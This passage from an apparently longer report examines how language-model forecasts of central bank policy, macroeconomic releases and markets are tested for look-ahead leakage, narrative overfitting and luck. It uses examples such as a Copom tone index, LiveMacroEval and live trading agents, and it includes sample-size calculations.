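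A safer approach is to save the pages before the event and let the model search only those copies. For past events, web archives can supply versions with a capture date, which is better evidence of when the text existed than the date printed on the page. The search program should rank pages without using clicks or links made after the forecast date, and the researcher should log every page the model opened. A forecast should not count as free of look-ahead leakage if the researcher can't establish from the log what a page contained on the forecast date.

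## Testing for overfitting to historical narratives

A backtest with no leakage can still mislead if the researcher knows what happened later. Suppose an economist writes a prompt for scoring FOMC statements and finds that the scores stay dovish through late 2021, when most accounts now say the Fed was turning hawkish. The economist adds a line about treating worries over persistent inflation as hawkish, then plots the scores again. After ten such changes, the index's turning points match those in the historical accounts. This can happen even if the model has no information about what the Fed did next, and it can also happen with a dictionary or a point-in-time model, because the economist's knowledge of the outcome shaped the scoring rules.

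The resulting index is overfitted to historical narratives. It matches the accepted story of a few past episodes but fails in a new one. Leakage tests won't detect this problem because they examine only the model.

### How an index comes to fit the story

Central banks publish a lot of text but rarely change direction. The FOMC issued its first post-meeting statement in February 1994, according to Rugaber, and over the next three decades it went through five main tightening cycles, starting in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2015 and 2022. Statements within a cycle mostly repeat one another, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to two hundred. A useless index with an even chance of getting the direction right in each cycle would be right in all five about 3 percent of the time, and in at least four about 19 percent of the time.

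Revising the prompt gives a useless index more chances. If a researcher tests 20 independent useless prompts at the 5 percent significance level, the probability of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If 20 independent prompts with no predictive power are each tested at the 5 percent level, the probability that at least one appears significant is about 64 percent. The probability would be lower for prompts that differ by only a few words, because they aren't independent. Testing each prompt at the 0.25 percent level (5 percent divided by 20) reduces the probability to about 5 percent, provided the count of 20 includes abandoned prompts.

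The same phrase can also come before different outcomes in different cycles. The FOMC said in January 2004 that it could be "patient" in removing support for the economy, and it started raising rates that June. It used the word again in December 2014, a year before the next rise. In January 2019 it said again that it would be patient, and six months later it cut rates. An expert would read all three statements as signs that the Fed was in no hurry to raise rates, but a forecasting rule fitted to the first two would have predicted a rise after the third.

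Central banks' vocabulary changes when they adopt new tools. *Gauging the Sentiment of Federal Open Market Committee Communications* (2025) covers 1999 to 2022 with separate dictionaries for ordinary interest-rate policy, asset purchases and forward guidance. Asset-purchase terms would have been of little use in a dictionary from 2005. News coverage changes too. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) separately measures the tone of coverage about the past, present and future, and finds that the correlations between these measures vary across policy regimes from 1980 to 2024.

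Prompts for large models can reflect the same kind of history. Kanelis's slides on the Bundesbank's MILA system show a prompt whose scoring scale reserves the lowest score, −0.30, for a clear commitment to rate cuts or an explicit announcement of a long-lasting expansionary policy. The second criterion describes the ECB of the 2010s well, but it's unclear how useful it will be for a central bank that avoids making promises.

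### Three dates in a Brazilian prompt

The framework in *Reading Copom's Tone* has part of the accepted story written into its prompt. Its author, Gabriel de Macedo Santos, used a language model to label 1,498 sentences from 80 statements by Copom, Brazil's rate-setting committee, between August 2016 and August 2026. The model also picked out hawkish and dovish phrases and gave each a weight from 0 to 1. The score for a statement is

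(w_H × H − w_D × D) / (H + D + N),

where H, D and N count hawkish, dovish and neutral sentences, and w_H and w_D are the average weights of the hawkish and dovish phrases. The statement of August 2021 had 14 hawkish sentences, no dovish ones and 4 neutral ones. Without weights it would score 14/18, or 0.78. Its published score is 0.57, which implies an average hawkish weight of about 0.73.

The prompt includes three calibration anchors: strongly dovish for March 2020, at the start of the pandemic; hawkish for May 2021, early in a steep run of rate rises; and dovish for August 2023, when Copom started cutting rates again. The model produced every label and weight with these anchors in its prompt, so only the formula is independent of them. If the anchors give little more than a date and a rating, they can help only a model that already knows what happened on those dates.

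Some of the results depend on the anchors less than others.

| Result | Value | Is it independent of the anchors? |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 2021–2023 | +0.263 | No. Two of the three anchors fall in these years. |
| Most dovish statement, January 2017 | −0.357 | Partly. No anchor falls in this easing cycle. |
| Hawkish statement, January 2025 | +0.479 | Partly. This tightening cycle began after the last anchor. |
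| Correlation between tone and guidance | 0.719 | Only the guidance half, at most. |

The January 2017 and January 2025 readings are the most encouraging because they come from cycles with no anchor. But Santos wrote the prompt already knowing the history of the whole decade, and both readings match the usual account of it.

Santos notes that the final scores differ materially from the values the anchors suggest. The model therefore didn't simply copy the anchors. But the prompt contains expected answers only for the anchor dates, and the index didn't match those answers.

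The correlation of 0.719 is between the tone score and a separate score for forward guidance. The guidance score is the direction of the next move (−1, 0 or 1) multiplied by how explicit the guidance is (0, 0.5 or 1). It comes from a second prompt, which doesn't appear to contain the anchors. Santos says the correlation isn't independent validation, because both scores come from a language model reading the same documents.

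There is also less information in the correlation than 80 statements would suggest. Santos gives average scores for three periods:

| Period | Statements | Average tone | Average guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016–2020 | 35 | −0.078 | −0.457 |
| 2021–2023 | 24 | +0.263 | +0.458 |
| 2024–August 2026 | 21 | +0.237 | −0.024 |

These averages and the published spread of the scores imply that at least half of the covariance between tone and guidance comes from differences between the three periods. Any two measures that were low before 2021 and high during the rate rises would show much of the same correlation.

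The framework has no human-labelled test set, so nobody knows how accurate its labels are. Santos hasn't tested whether the index predicts Copom's decisions either. The bank Itaú reports that iSent, the index that inspired this one, has a correlation of 0.79 with the current rate change and 0.77 with the next, but Santos warns against crediting the new index with those results. Even iSent's 0.77 is hard to interpret, because rate changes tend to follow others in the same direction.

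Santos recommends eight further tests, such as having economists label sentences and trying other models and prompts, but none of them holds out a whole cycle. Another test could score the 80 statements again without the anchors, and then with false anchors that call March 2020 hawkish and May 2021 dovish. At about 19 sentences per statement, each version would take only around 80 calls to the model. If the turning points moved with the false anchors, the index would depend more on the prompt than on the text.

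### Praise for finding known turns

*AI Fed情绪指数上线 美联储立场切换信号更准* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese news item from October 22, describes a daily "AI Fed" index with the same weakness. The index combines the chair's speeches with FOMC statements, minutes and votes, with 100 as neutral. The item cites a research note that praises the index for identifying the hawkish turn of late 2021, the dovish turn of the third quarter of 2024 and a possible return to tightening in 2026.

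Even the last of these was hardly a forecast by the time of the report. The Fed had already taken what Warsh called "our policy action in September", and credit conditions tightened afterwards, as the committee expected.

Three correct turns are very weak evidence. If a useless index has an even chance of pointing the right way at each turn, it will get all three right one time in eight. If its builders try 20 independent versions, the probability that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93 percent. The report doesn't include the number of versions the builders tried or a count of false alarms. The false alarms matter because an index that swings often enough will have a swing near every real turn.

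In the report, a gold fund rose by an average of 0.16 percent on the day after a dovish reading, and a fund of 20-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.11 percent on the day after a hawkish one. These figures need to be compared with ordinary days. The gold price roughly doubled over 2024 and 2025, or about 0.14 percent per trading day. Long-dated Treasury funds lost about 30 percent in 2022, or roughly 0.15 percent a day. If most of the dovish readings came in 2024 and 2025 and most of the hawkish ones in 2022, the index may have had no predictive value beyond these trends.

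A benchmark can reward agreement with the accepted account of history. *用 AI 来“接管”投资时钟* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, describes a test in which AI systems divided economic history into phases using raw data, charts or the analysts' own logic. The benchmark was the analysts' dating of the same phases, so a system would lose marks for finding a real turning point the analysts had missed. One of the three criteria was how complete a story the phases formed. The systems given the analysts' logic matched the consensus efficiently, but 王 cautions that this isn't the same as independent reasoning.

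MILA's scores also follow the familiar account. The Bundesbank reports that they were mostly dovish at the height of the pandemic, markedly hawkish during the rate rises of 2022 and 2023, and more balanced in 2024. Failing to show this pattern would count against the index, but a chart of the ECB's interest rate shows much the same pattern.

### Varying what the model may know

Hindsight can distort how a model reads Fed statements, as well as old housing news. In June 2021, the FOMC said that inflation had risen, "largely reflecting transitory factors". An expert at the time would have called this dovish because it was a reason not to raise rates. Later commentators describe the word "transitory" as a major misjudgement by the Fed. A model trained on their accounts might exaggerate how dovish the sentence was, or read it as the start of the tightening cycle that followed.

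One way to look for this effect is to vary the information the model may use. In *Decoding Central Bank Communication*, Hartwig, Schäfer and Jüngling (2025) had ChatGPT-5 score 201 Fed and ECB documents from 2019 to 2024 using the document alone, information up to its publication, or all the information it had.

The most useful comparison for detecting hindsight is between a statement's score when the model may use knowledge up to publication and its score when the model may use everything it knows. If the first score is −0.3 and the second is −0.7, the difference suggests that later events changed the reading. A difference between the first score and one based on the document alone is less worrying, because a well-informed reader at the time would also have used knowledge from outside the document.

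Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The wording might be clear enough that context doesn't matter, or the model might have used the same later knowledge in all three conditions despite the instruction. The second explanation is a serious possibility because models often fail to follow such instructions. Repeating the comparison with a point-in-time model would help rule it out.

Hartwig and colleagues report a six-month lead over rate changes, but they don't break it down by condition, and it is based on very few policy turns. The sample covers the pandemic easing and the tightening that followed at two central banks, which started raising rates within four months of each other in 2022. A six-month lead would put the Fed's turn in September 2021, close to its date in the accepted narrative.

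### A Fed that says less

Every index discussed so far was trained on data from a period when central banks communicated more each decade. Milo (November 2026) documents that Warsh has reversed this trend at the Fed to shift investors' attention from the Fed to economic data.

Besides shortening its statements, the Fed is reducing its communication in other ways. Warsh submitted no interest-rate forecast for the Fed's June projections, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. According to 财联社's *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026), he has cut the question time at press conferences from about 45 minutes to about 30. The FOMC will issue seven policy statements in 2027 instead of eight, and Warsh expects six policy meetings in 2028. Seven statements at the June length would total about 900 words, compared with about 2,700 for eight at the April 2026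 length.

When a central bank drops text from its statements, an index of its policy stance can move even if the stance hasn't changed. Suppose an old statement has five hawkish sentences, one dovish and six neutral, and three of the hawkish ones are forward guidance. If the index is hawkish sentences minus dovish ones, divided by all sentences, the statement scores 4/12, or 0.33. Without the guidance it scores 1/9, or 0.11. The index would show a sharp dovish turn even though no committee member had changed their mind.

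Researchers can already measure this effect by deleting the forward guidance from old statements, cutting what remains to about 130 words and scoring the statements again. If the scores change greatly, the index isn't comparable before and after June 2026. The brief statements of the 1990s would be another useful test, since Rugaber reports that Warsh often cites Alan Greenspan, the chair at that time, as a model.

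The relationship between wording and markets may also change. Milo finds that professional forecasters devote about 25 percent of their research to the Fed on average, and up to 40 percent just before a meeting. If Warsh succeeds in lowering those shares, a hawkish phrase might move yields less than it used to, or it might move them more because investors would have fewer phrases to study. Warsh had chaired only four policy meetings by the end of October, too few to tell.

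Some firms have responded by using older material from the Fed chair's own record. 财联社's *用AI撬开沃什的嘴？* (2026) describes WarshGPT, which the investment firm F/m Investments built with Claude from nearly 1,800 of Warsh's documents and remarks. The firm doesn't let it make forecasts, which seems wise. Warsh became chair only two months before the tool's launch, so most of the material must come from his earlier roles, including years as an outside critic of the Fed. As a critic, he could call for higher rates without having to win a vote or worry about the bond market.

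### Leaving out a whole cycle

The most direct check is to hide an entire cycle while building the index:

1. Divide the texts into cycles before looking at any scores.
2. Set one cycle aside, along with its labels, example sentences and anchors.
3. Write and revise the prompt using only the other cycles.
4. Score the missing cycle once, and repeat the process for each of the others.

If the index is much less accurate on the missing cycles, it has probably learned the details of particular episodes. Step 3 is hard because a researcher can't forget 2008 or 2022. It helps to take the definitions from a textbook, or to have someone who hasn't seen the charts write them. The model may also know the missing cycle from training, so the check works best with a point-in-time model.

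Published work has come close to this check. LabelFusion-TS was trained on sentences up to September 2015 and tested on later ones, so the test years included a tightening cycle that the training labels didn't cover. *From Tone to Trajectory* (Feldkircher, Kardos and Nielbo, 2026) looked at crises separately.

Feldkircher and colleagues used 11 hawkish and 13 dovish example phrases to score central bank statements. A language model converts each phrase into an embedding, and the difference between the two groups' average embeddings gives a direction from dovish to hawkish. A new text's score is its position along that direction. They tracked this score from the opening to the close of each of 262 ECB statements and 219 Fed statements from about 1999 to 2025.

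At both the ECB and the Fed, statements that were hawkish, or became more hawkish towards the end, generally signalled rate rises. This relationship was stable across crises at the ECB, but at the Fed it reversed sharply during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, when hawkish wording went with cuts. One possible reason is that the FOMC was still warning about inflation in the summer of 2008, a few months before it cut rates almost to zero. Forecasts of Fed decisions based on the average relationship would have been wrong during these two crises, when accurate forecasts were most useful.

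This is good evidence that a rule fitted to normal times can fail in a crisis. It isn't a full leave-one-cycle-out test, which would also require choosing the example phrases without using the held-out episode. One of the dovish phrases includes the words "continue asset purchases", which neither central bank would have said in 2000.

### Another central bank and altered texts

Testing an index on a central bank that wasn't used to build it is easier than holding out a whole cycle. The encoder trained on the World Central Banks dataset passed a test of this kind on the Czech National Bank. The IMF's multilingual encoder was tested differently. Gregarek (2026) lists its 1,200 labelled sentences as 60 percent real central bank text, 20 percent written by experts and 20 percent written by a language model. The team trained the encoder on all the invented sentences and half the real ones, then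 tested it on the other 360 real ones. Testing only on real text is sensible, because the invented sentences are probably more stereotypically hawkish or dovish than what officials say. But the data was split by sentence, so the same banks and cycles could appear in both the training and test sets.

Testing a prompt on a second central bank may not show that it generalizes, because most central banks cut rates in 2020 and raised them in 2021 or 2022. A prompt fitted to the Fed's experience could pass at the Bank of England for the same reason it passed at the Fed. The Bank of Japan would be a harder test because it kept its rate below zero until March 2024 and then raised rates while most others were cutting.

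Researchers can also change only the names and dates in a text. For the Copom index, they could move the March 2020 statement to 2014 and attribute it to an invented central bank. Its score should barely change, because the sentences are otherwise the same. A large change would suggest that the model was scoring the historical episode rather than the text. The second fake date test by Eliseev and Seleznev applies a similar idea to forecasts, and none of the models they tested passed. It is also important to check the reverse. If researchers change inflation from 9 percent to 1 percent, some of the labels should change.

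### Freezing the prompt

Fixing the prompt before seeing any results prevents researchers from revising it until the chart looks right. Econvitals calls its scoring instructions a "fixed, frozen rubric". But a frozen prompt may have been revised many times before it was frozen, so the date of the freeze and a record of earlier versions both matter.

The Macro Sentinel, an anonymous dashboard that scores Fed documents with Claude, set its pass mark in advance. The market's expected peak for interest rates had to rise the day after the score turned more hawkish, and the score had to explain at least 5 percent of the variation. The site reports that the score passed both tests. A score with no predictive value would pass both about 8 percent of the time with 40 days of data, and about 2 percent of the time with 80. The tests used past data, so whoever wrote the prompt already knew what had happened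 in that period.

The model has to be frozen as well as the prompt. The Copom framework keeps old labels and sends only new statements to the model, so its history stays fixed. But if the model changes, a jump in the index could come from the new model rather than from Copom. The files Santos supplied don't identify the model or the prompt version, which makes such a jump hard to trace.

The Fed's new style is a problem for researchers who keep a prompt frozen, because instructions written for 341-word statements may not suit 132-word ones. A researcher who rewrites the instructions should run both versions on the old and new statements and publish both series. The new version's track record starts on the day it is frozen, even if it fits earlier years well.

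## Running live tests on events that have not happened yet

One way to build that record is a live test, in which the researcher saves each forecast before the event and scores it afterwards. The model can't have learned the outcome in training or found it on the web, because nobody knew it yet. In a post-cutoff test on stored data, a wrong cutoff date or a search result can still reveal the outcome to the model.

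Outsiders also need a record they can trust. The researcher should save the prompt, the model version and the time, along with the market price or consensus forecast at that moment, and choose the scoring rule before the first event. Publishing every forecast as soon as it is made prevents anyone from dropping the failures later. If the forecasts are commercially valuable, the researcher can instead publish a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a number.

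Live tests have weaknesses of their own. Events arrive slowly, and they may all come from one kind of market, such as a year of rising share prices. A model with web access can copy a published forecast. The developer may replace the model before the test has produced enough results to be informative.

### Sixteen indicators, every hour

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed live test of economic estimates so far in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* In their benchmark, LiveMacroEval, models nowcast sixteen American indicators, estimating each figure before the statistical agency publishes it. The indicators cover production, household demand and inflation, the labor market, and housing.

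GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3 searched the web and produced new estimates every hour. For March inflation, they started at the end of March and stopped when the official figure came out on April 10. The main test covered releases from December 1, 2025 to May 5, 2026.

Zhao and colleagues compared the models with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. For growth, inflation and unemployment, they also used nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks as benchmarks. The weakest benchmark was ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates each indicator from its own past values.

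GPT-5 also kept making estimates for five days after three of the releases. Its estimates moved to the official figures within a day, so a live test of a model with web access depends on accurate timestamps.

### The LiveMacro Score

Average errors are hard to compare across indicators, because home sales come in thousands and inflation in tenths of a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues instead weight each indicator by how strongly share prices usually react to it. They first measure how far the model's nowcast is from the consensus:

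implied surprise = (nowcast − consensus) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of past gaps between the released figure and the consensus. Multiplying the implied surprise by β, the usual reaction of S&P 500 futures to a surprise of one σ, gives a predicted return. The actual return runs from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. The consensus always predicts a return of zero, because it implies no surprise. The score is

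LiveMacro Score = (C − M) / (C + M),

where C is the sum of the consensus's squared errors in predicting returns and M is the sum of the model's. A positive score beats the consensus and zero ties with it.

Suppose a model predicts that inflation will be one σ above the consensus and retail sales one σ below it. Futures typically fall by about 11 basis points after an inflation surprise of that size and by about 6 after such a retail sales surprise, so the predicted returns are −11 and −6. If the actual returns are −15 and +5, C is 15² + 5² = 250 and M is 4² + 11² = 137. The score is (250 − 137)/(250 + 137), or about 0.29.

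Even perfect nowcasts would score well below 1, because share prices also move for other reasons during those 35 minutes. The published figures for a later test, in July and August 2026, imply that perfect nowcasts would have scored about 0.13 if shares had reacted to surprises as they had in the past.

### A fragile tie with the economists

The second column of scores uses the median nowcast from the day before each release instead of the last one.

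| | Last nowcast | Median from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, which is a good result because the consensus is notoriously hard to beat. But its positive score means little. Using each of GPT-5's last five nowcasts in turn gives an average score of −0.010. The positive score also depends on two indicators, a survey of manufacturers (+0.0093) and consumer price inflation (+0.0088), while the other fourteen together contributed about −0.014.

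The 90 percent interval for GPT-5 includes zero, but it accounts only for uncertainty about how share prices react to surprises. It treats the releases as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the score might change over another five months. Sixteen indicators produce fewer than 80 releases in five months, and about ten of those largely determine the result because the manufacturing survey and consumer price inflation carry 61 percent of the weight.

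The models' best results were on production, where GPT-5 had the top score of +0.057, and housing, where Qwen3-235B had the top score of +0.060. But when Zhao and colleagues split the overall score by indicator, the four models' average contribution was slightly negative even for these two groups.

The models did much worse on demand and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Fed targets accounted for 87 percent of the average shortfall. The models had little room to beat the economists on consumer price inflation, because the economists' consensus was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual figure in four of the five months. The models also missed sudden turns. Retail sales rose 1.7 percent in March. The consensus was 1.4 percent, but all four models forecast between 0.4 and 0.6 percent.

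### Did the models copy the economists?

A model could tie with the consensus by looking it up. Zhao and colleagues' argument that this was impossible because Bloomberg distributes its survey only through paid terminals seems too strong. For their own later test, they took the Bloomberg consensus from Investing.com, a public website. The prompt told the models to look for consensus forecasts, and about 5 percent of GPT-5's citations that summer were to Investing.com or a similar site.

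Their statistical checks are better evidence. The models' final nowcasts were typically 0.42σ from the consensus, and the gap didn't close as the release approached. For inflation and growth, day-to-day changes in the nowcasts correlated little with changes in the consensus or the Fed's nowcasts (a median of 0.11, ignoring the sign). GPT-5's largest revisions were also no more common within 24 hours of a Fed update than at other times. The retail sales miss is also evidence against copying, because a model that copied the consensus would have answered 1.4 percent.

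This makes simple copying unlikely, but a model could still start from a published forecast and adjust it. On April 8, GPT-5 raised its estimate of March inflation from about 2.7 to about 3 percent within a few hours. Zhao and colleagues link the change to that day's gasoline stocks report and Fed minutes. But they didn't record what the model had searched for, and the Cleveland Fed's public nowcast was already at 2.8 percent or higher. Running the same model with forecasting sites blocked would show how much it relies on them.

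Forecasts of football matches show what heavy reliance on a published forecast might look like. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models with web access forecast all 104 matches. Their probabilities stayed close to those implied by the betting market, and none beat it.

### Betting on the nowcasts

LiveMacroEval's second measure simulates bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract covers a range, such as growth between 2.0 and 2.5 percent, and pays $1 if the official figure falls in it. Every hour, the simulation bets $1 on the range containing the model's latest nowcast. If a contract for that range costs 25 cents, the bet buys four contracts and makes a $3 profit if the model is right or loses $1 if it is wrong.

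On inflation, bets based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts returned 91.5 percent, and bets based on Bloomberg's consensus returned 44.2 percent. The two Qwen models made 11.2 and 1.0 percent, while GPT-5 lost 40.2 percent and Claude lost 72.0 percent. On unemployment, Claude did best, and every bet based on the consensus lost. All four models made money on economic growth, and three beat the Atlanta Fed.

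Rankings that change this much suggest that luck played a large part. The hundreds of hourly bets on each indicator all settled on only five figures: one for growth, two for inflation and two for unemployment. In the growth market, the New York Fed's nowcast won 110 consecutive bets at an average price of 11 cents, but these count as one success because they all settled on the same growth figure.

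The measure also penalizes a nowcast just outside the winning range as much as one that is far off. Real bets would have been harder to place at the quoted prices. Trading in the entire market for January inflation totaled only about $69,000.

### A team of agents

Zhao and colleagues ran a second live test on releases from July 9 to August 7, 2026. It compared one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team built from the same model, in which one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently, and a third combined their answers.

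| | LiveMacro Score | Average size of implied surprise | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | −0.080 | 0.97σ | 38% |
| One agent with a financial plug-in | −0.055 | 0.80σ | 31% |
| Team | +0.020 | 0.26σ | 54% |

The actual surprises averaged 0.62σ, so the single agent's nowcasts were too far from the consensus. The team's nowcasts were more cautious, perhaps because combining two estimates often gives a number between them. Moving the single agent's nowcasts closer to the consensus would have raised its score towards zero but not above it, because they were usually on the wrong side of the consensus.

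The team's lead of 0.100 over the single agent could be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.093 to +0.209. If each indicator came out about once in that month, 54 percent and 38 percent differ by only two or three releases. The team's lead was statistically significant on a related score that replaces the noisy share returns with the weighted surprises. The team took about 15 minutes per run, and runs logged in late August averaged 173 web searches.

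GPT-5 scored −0.118 in the same weeks. One month is too short to show that it had become worse, but the result is a reason not to assume that its earlier tie reflected a stable ability.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Forecasters usually score predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

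Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had error scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), and newer versions did no better than older ones. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that ended in "yes" scored 0.216, so the best model reduced the error by about 15 percent. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast.

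All the questions had already been settled, so this was not a live test. Three of the four Claude models have training cutoffs after June 2025, so some of the later questions, which Li and colleagues call "post-cutoff", were settled before those models' cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is January 2026, and roughly 490 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions were settled before then. Leakage probably didn't help much, since the best score came from Claude Opus 4.1, the only Claude model whose "post-cutoff" questions were all settled after its cutoff.

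The study also provides little evidence about finance. Only 14 of the later questions were financial, the models couldn't search the web, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the models' forecasts with market prices. A constant forecast is much easier to beat than prices set by traders who follow the news.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models against traders in *Prediction Arena*, giving six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. On Polymarket, another prediction market, where the same models traded from February 9, the average loss was only 1.1 percent. The difference suggests that returns depended on more than forecasting ability. The models chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but could search for their own on Polymarket.

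A model may need hundreds of questions to show that it beats a market. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts a realistic advantage over a busy prediction market at 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. In the study by Li and colleagues, the difference between two Claude models' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. If the gap between a model and the market varies as much, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes

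(2 × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 100

independent questions for an advantage of 0.03, and 900 for an advantage of 0.01.

### Central bank decisions

The FOMC makes eight decisions a year, so a live test with one question per decision would take more than twelve years to reach 100 questions. This may be one reason no live test of models' central bank forecasts appears to have come out in 2026.

The closest work uses LLM agents to simulate the committee. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), agents with different policy beliefs debate the decision. In *FedSight AI* (2025), agents study economic data and Fed texts, deliberate and vote. The paper reports 93.75 percent accuracy on recent meetings, which matches 15 correct decisions out of 16, or about two years of meetings. Its summary of results does not indicate that the forecasts came before the decisions.

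Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because investors usually know what the Fed will do by the day before the announcement. A useful live test would record a probability for each possible decision several weeks ahead, alongside the probabilities implied by futures prices. Including other central banks would provide more decisions to test, although many of these banks respond to the same global shocks.

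### Live trading

Live trading tests produce a new return every day, but the ones so far have been short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models for 50 days on American shares and Polymarket contracts. Agent Market Arena, described in *When Agents Trade* (2025), had been running for two months when its creators reported on it. In Alpha Arena, models trade with real money and without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) covers its first two seasons.

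*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers a 21-day period in February and March 2026 when about 3,500 users funded agents to trade twelve volatile cryptocurrencies with real money. Only 16 percent of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so an agent that bought and later sold needed a gain of nearly 5 percent to break even.

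The second group of agents, from June to August, traded mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, 41 percent of the group's completed trades made a profit, compared with 50 percent for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favored successful traders. But the simulation inflated the agents' results by filling every order at the current price, regardless of size.

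*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5 percent between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. The account ran on fixed fallback rules, without the language-model analysts the system was designed around, so the result does not test a language model.

### How long a trading test has to run

After T years, the standard error of a strategy's average return is the standard deviation of its annual returns divided by √T. Dividing the average return above cash by that error gives the t-statistic in terms of the annual Sharpe ratio:

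t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √T.

Setting t to 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives T = (2 / Sharpe ratio)². But a strategy tested for that long has about an even chance of reaching the threshold, since luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Raising the chance to 80 percent requires a test twice as long.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80 percent chance |
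|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |

Trading every hour instead of every day doesn't shorten the test unless it raises the Sharpe ratio. The formula assumes that the strategy's quality stays constant and that returns on different days are unrelated. If either assumption fails, the test may need to be longer.

Turning the formula around shows how well a strategy would have to perform for a short test to reach significance.

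| Test | Length | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues, real money | 21 days | 8.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | 57 days | 5.1 |
| *LiveTradeBench* | 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 170 days | 2.9 |

All of these are far above the stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio of 0.4 to 0.5, so a profit in any of these tests would have been weak evidence of skill. Ranking several models, like trying many prompts, makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If six unskilled models trade independently, the chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2 is about 13 percent.

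*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports backtests of about a year each, in which the 95 percent interval for a typical Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, almost exactly the width the formula gives. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst of the six models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so a single run of each can't rank most of them. Researchers can't rerun a live test on the same days to settle the ranking, and a model released next year can never trade those days live.

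### The models change first

Language models become outdated in well under four years. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 had started trading with GPT-4 on its release in March 2023, its expected t-statistic would not reach 2 until March 2027, by which time nobody would choose GPT-4 for the job.

Newer models came out before even the 57-day test on Kalshi ended, and Zhang and colleagues added four of them for the last three days, trading with simulated money. LiveMacroEval's main test used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models have since replaced. Its July test still used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although version 4.6 was already available. The Claude and Qwen models in the Brier score study also have successors. None of these results shows how well the best models of December 2026 can forecast.

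An investor can instead test a procedure that includes changing models. For example, the investor might switch every January to whichever model scores best on a fixed set of reading tasks, while keeping the prompt and trading rules the same. The track record is then for the procedure as a whole and can continue through each switch. It will take just as long to reach statistical significance and can't show which model produced the returns, but the investor will still be using the procedure that was tested.
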